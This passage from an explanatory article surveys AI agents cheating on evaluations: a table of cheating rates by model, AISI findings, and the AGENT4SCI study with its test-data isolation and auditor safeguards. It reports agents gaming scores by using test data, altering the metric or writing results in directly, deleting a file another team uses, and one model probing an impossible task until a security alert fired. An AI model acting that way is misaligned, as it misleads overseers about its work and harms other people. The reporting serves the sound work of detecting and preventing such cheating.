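| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain. There are 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheats in one of them adds four points to its average. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between Astra and the two Claude models. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between these three models and the bottom two is far too large for one scenario to explain.

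Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes harm to other people. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage, and a run counts as cheating if the agent deletes a file another team is using. The rates therefore describe how an agent behaves when a scenario includes a bad shortcut, and they can't be used to work out how many points of a model's score on SWE-bench or Cybench came from cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells evaluations to AI developers.

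AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how much it cheated in security tests, although every model cheated in some runs. It suspects that how a company trains its models matters more. Faults in a task can also contribute to cheating. A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible, and the model kept looking for a way around it until it set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage.

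### Keeping the test data away from the agent

By the time cheating is detected, the run is already spoiled, so it is better to make cheating difficult from the start. AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks, is a good example. An agent receives a published paper with its code and data, and has 12 hours to improve on the paper's best model. The tasks include predicting the strength of carbon sinks, identifying molecules and mapping dead trees.

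In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first had the agent work on the original files and report its own score. In 5 of 12 pilot tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation by reporting results for a favourable part of the test data, using the test data to make choices, changing how the score was calculated or writing the results in directly. Zhong and colleagues partly blame the files, which often lacked a clear definition of the score or a fixed split between training and test data.

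They then rebuilt every task and split each run into three stages:

1. The agent under test works only with training data and, where available, validation data, which let it check its progress. It can't open the test data.
2. A separate agent, in its own isolated environment, takes the finished model and scores it on the test data.
3. An auditing agent reads the trajectory and the submitted files and looks for the four kinds of gaming seen in the pilot, or any other misconduct.

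On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents tested improved on the published result, and the auditor flagged no runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average improvement of 10.4%. Because it was also the default auditor, Zhong and colleagues had three different agents audit half of the runs again, and the verdicts agreed. The auditors had also caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with them.

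The drop from 5 in 12 tasks to none is too large to be chance. But the tasks were different, clearer and better prepared, and the agents could no longer reach the test data, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed. Keeping the test data out of the agents' reach is probably a more dependable safeguard than the auditor, because it works even if the auditor misses something. The auditors' success in the pilot shows only that they recognise cheating that people had already found.

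Even when validation and test data are separate, an agent can choose a method because it happens to suit the validation data. That gain disappears on the test data, so it doesn't inflate the final score.

These safeguards took a lot of human work. Zhong and colleagues could use ten benchmarks from 497 candidate papers at one conference. They reproduced each paper's main result before including it, wrote missing training software for three benchmarks and set aside new validation data for two. Two reviewers then checked each finished task independently and reran the code wherever they disagreed.
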